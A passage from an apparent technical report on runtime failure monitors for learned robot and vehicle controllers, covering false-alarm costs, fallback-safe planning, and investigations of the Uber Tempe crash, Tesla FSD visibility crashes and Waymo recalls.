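The simplest response to a warning is to stop the robot and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when this is worthwhile. They counted each reset as ten times the length of a typical successful run, then tested the monitor that timed how long the gripper had been almost still. It detected 88% of a pretrained controller's failures in changed scenes, on average 87 steps before the time limit. Each detection saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while each false alarm wasted about 1.24, because the robot had to repeat a run that would have succeeded. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 detections.

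At that rate, the monitor was worth using only if it raised false alarms in at most about 1% of successful runs. It raised them in 7.25%, so never intervening was better. Even a detector that stopped every failure at the first step would be worth using only with false alarms in at most about 3%. The researchers also set a SAFE-style predictor's threshold for 5% false alarms, but it averaged 26.5% on new tasks. It did do better than never intervening in three of six tests with deliberately weakened controllers, which failed more often.

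These results depend on how much harm a failure does. In the simulation, a failed run only wasted time. If a failure can break a gripper or injure someone, early detection matters far more, and many false alarms may be acceptable.

A backup controller can try to rescue the run instead. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout each run, restarted it from those states and compared the outcomes. Only 14 of 66 failures included a moment from which the original controller had at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the arm could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, sometimes put down what it was holding, and pulled back. In the other 32, neither response would have been likely to work even if an alarm had gone off at the first step. The script did harm with one weakened controller, for which 50 of 51 failures were recoverable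 if it continued, but only 43 if it ran the script first.

The robot can also ask a person for help, which works best when it can wait safely. An arm above an empty table can hold still for a minute, but a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall. A drone that cuts its motors will crash, and a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it. An arm holding a pan over a flame also creates a new danger if it stops.

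A robot needs to have a safe response available before a warning comes. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) require this during normal operation in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans several steps ahead using a model of the robot and carries out only the start of each plan. Their version accepts a plan only if, at every step, the robot could still switch to a fallback that keeps it safe without the learned perception system. A monitor with a conformal threshold triggers the switch when perception errors exceed what the planner can tolerate. They tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft.

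For a car, the condition means keeping a minimum distance clear ahead. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, and an alarm that comes half a second late adds another 10. The planner must therefore always keep 35 metres clear, which makes the car slower or more cautious even when perception works. The guarantee also depends on the fallback working as modelled. On ice that reduces braking to 2 m/s², the same car needs 110 metres, but a planner still set for dry road will have kept only 35 metres clear.

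## Investigations of deployed vehicles and robots

Most of the detailed public evidence about failures in real use comes from cars, because US agencies can obtain the data a vehicle recorded before a crash. Their investigators try to find out why a crash happened or whether a vehicle has a safety defect. They don't usually examine whether an input was unlike the training data, so their reports provide only indirect evidence of this.

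### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

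The car had a modular system rather than an end-to-end controller. Separate programs detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), classified them, predicted their paths and planned the car's motion. The NTSB report mentions machine learning only in general terms. The classifier was almost certainly learned, as is usual in such systems, but the report treats the most serious faults in the later steps as engineers' design decisions.

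The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated objects classified as "other" as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only from her measured movement and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

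The table follows the woman's classification in the car's records. The radar made the first detection, and the later classes came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the lane to the left |
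| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 3.6 metres, most of the width of a lane on this road, in the 2.6 seconds between the first lidar detection and the first "bicycle" label. Her earlier positions would therefore have shown that she was crossing. The software discarded those positions whenever it changed her classification, so classification errors also caused errors in her predicted path.

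At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and braking could prevent the collision only by exceeding Uber's limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for how quickly deceleration could increase. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator.

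When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and started to plan a gentle slowdown. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The time needed to brake was also an obstacle, since deceleration that rises at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained when the delay began.

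The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

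It is unclear whether the scene was out of distribution. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The company therefore knew about this behaviour, but its path prediction made little allowance for it. A person pushing a bicycle at night may have been rare in the classifier's training data, but the NTSB does not describe those data.

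The changing labels were also a sign of uncertainty, so this was not a case of a network being confidently wrong. Engineers could have programmed the car to slow down when the labels changed. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the classification, tracking, path prediction and emergency braking, so it is unclear from the simulation which change was decisive.

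### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car while a human driver remains responsible. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a kind of runtime monitor, a program to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating FSD crashes in reduced visibility in October 2024. It published its first findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected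 it.

In March 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, 2026). In July, the regulator asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way in October 2026. The regulator has so far expressed concern about an alleged defect but has not found that the defect exists.

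Tesla started work on an update to the detection program in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies that it probably would not have helped in the other six.

These crashes are better evidence of late warnings than of unfamiliar inputs. The regulator describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, so Tesla's training data may well have included them. If glare completely hid a car in the image, the problem was partial observability, which more training on similar images would not solve. If the car was still faintly visible, a better-trained network might have detected it.

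The public documents do not show which of these happened or how much of FSD is learned. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that the next version will have a much bigger neural network, so at least part of the system is a neural network. That does not show whether the program that checks the cameras' view is also one.

### Robotaxis in closed lanes

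In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driverless taxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed. Such a recall usually means a software update. The Washington Times (2026) lists one such event near Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, and reports that seven vehicles drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only a failure to recognise the zone would suggest an unfamiliar input. If the car recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else, the fault would have been in planning.

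Waymo began to update the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. In November, it filed another recall because its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes. This recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had already barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips throughout the US. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and had not yet finished a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

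The June update evidently did not cover every kind of closure. The later scenes may have differed from those the engineers used to develop the update, or the engineers may not have fully diagnosed the first events.

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a secondhand account of the company's filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The right action depended on an instruction that was no longer visible, just as the robot arm's right action depends on which side a block came from. The account does not establish whether the software had lost the instruction or had wrongly treated it as no longer applying.

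A vehicle can recognise an unusual scene and still respond wrongly. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes cars on faster roads that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. None of these recall descriptions identifies which parts of the software are learned.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

To show that an unfamiliar input caused a crash, investigators would need the training data to check how rare similar scenes were. They would also need the network, so they could change the suspected feature and see whether the output improved. Chakraborty and Bansal did this in simulation by covering the runway marking that had misled the taxiing aircraft. Finally, investigators would have to show that a correct output would have prevented the crash, given everything else the car and its driver were doing.

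Companies rarely publish this information. The NTSB's timeline lists the labels that Uber's software assigned, but not how confident the classifier was in each. NHTSA has asked Tesla which conditions FSD cannot recognise and how it identifies an obstructed view, including any confidence scores. The answers would help show whether the network was confidently wrong or was uncertain but did not alert the driver.

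It is sometimes uncertain whether the software was driving. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, and the driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, his statement was the main evidence that FSD was on, because investigators had not yet confirmed it from the car's data. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped on highways with driver assistance verified as active. Tesla withheld the crash narratives and software versions from the public records. The cars may have braked for a hazard that did not exist, or the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep.

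Crash records are also selective. Tesla told the regulator that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. Crash records also leave out unfamiliar scenes that the car handled well and those where a human driver intervened in time. Many recorded crashes, meanwhile, have little to do with the controller. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

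### What a failure rate would need

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, the amount of driving in which they could have happened. For FSD in reduced visibility, the exposure would be the distance driven with FSD engaged in glare, fog or dust, measured separately for each software version. The nine known crashes would be one per 10 million miles if that distance were 90 million miles, but one per million if it were 9 million. Even with an exact distance and a complete count, nine crashes are so few that the expected number could plausibly be between about 4 and 17.

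The regulator has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode. These figures would give the total exposure for FSD but would not separate clear days from foggy ones.

A comparison with human driving also needs a suitable baseline. Teslarati cites Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against a US average of about 699,000 miles, which makes FSD look roughly seven times safer. Teslas driven manually with active safety features cover about 2.1 million miles per major collision, and against that baseline the advantage falls to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. Neither comparison is broken down by visibility. Both also measure the software with a driver supervising it, so calculating a rate for the software alone would require knowing when the driver took over and what would otherwise have happened.

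The number of lane closures that Waymo's cars approached would be a better measure of exposure than miles. Without it, nobody can tell from the recall counts whether the June update reduced the failure rate. The events are also not independent, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. The seven cars that drove between cones on 18 May may therefore provide little more information than one car would have, so engineers would need to count distinct closures as well as cars.
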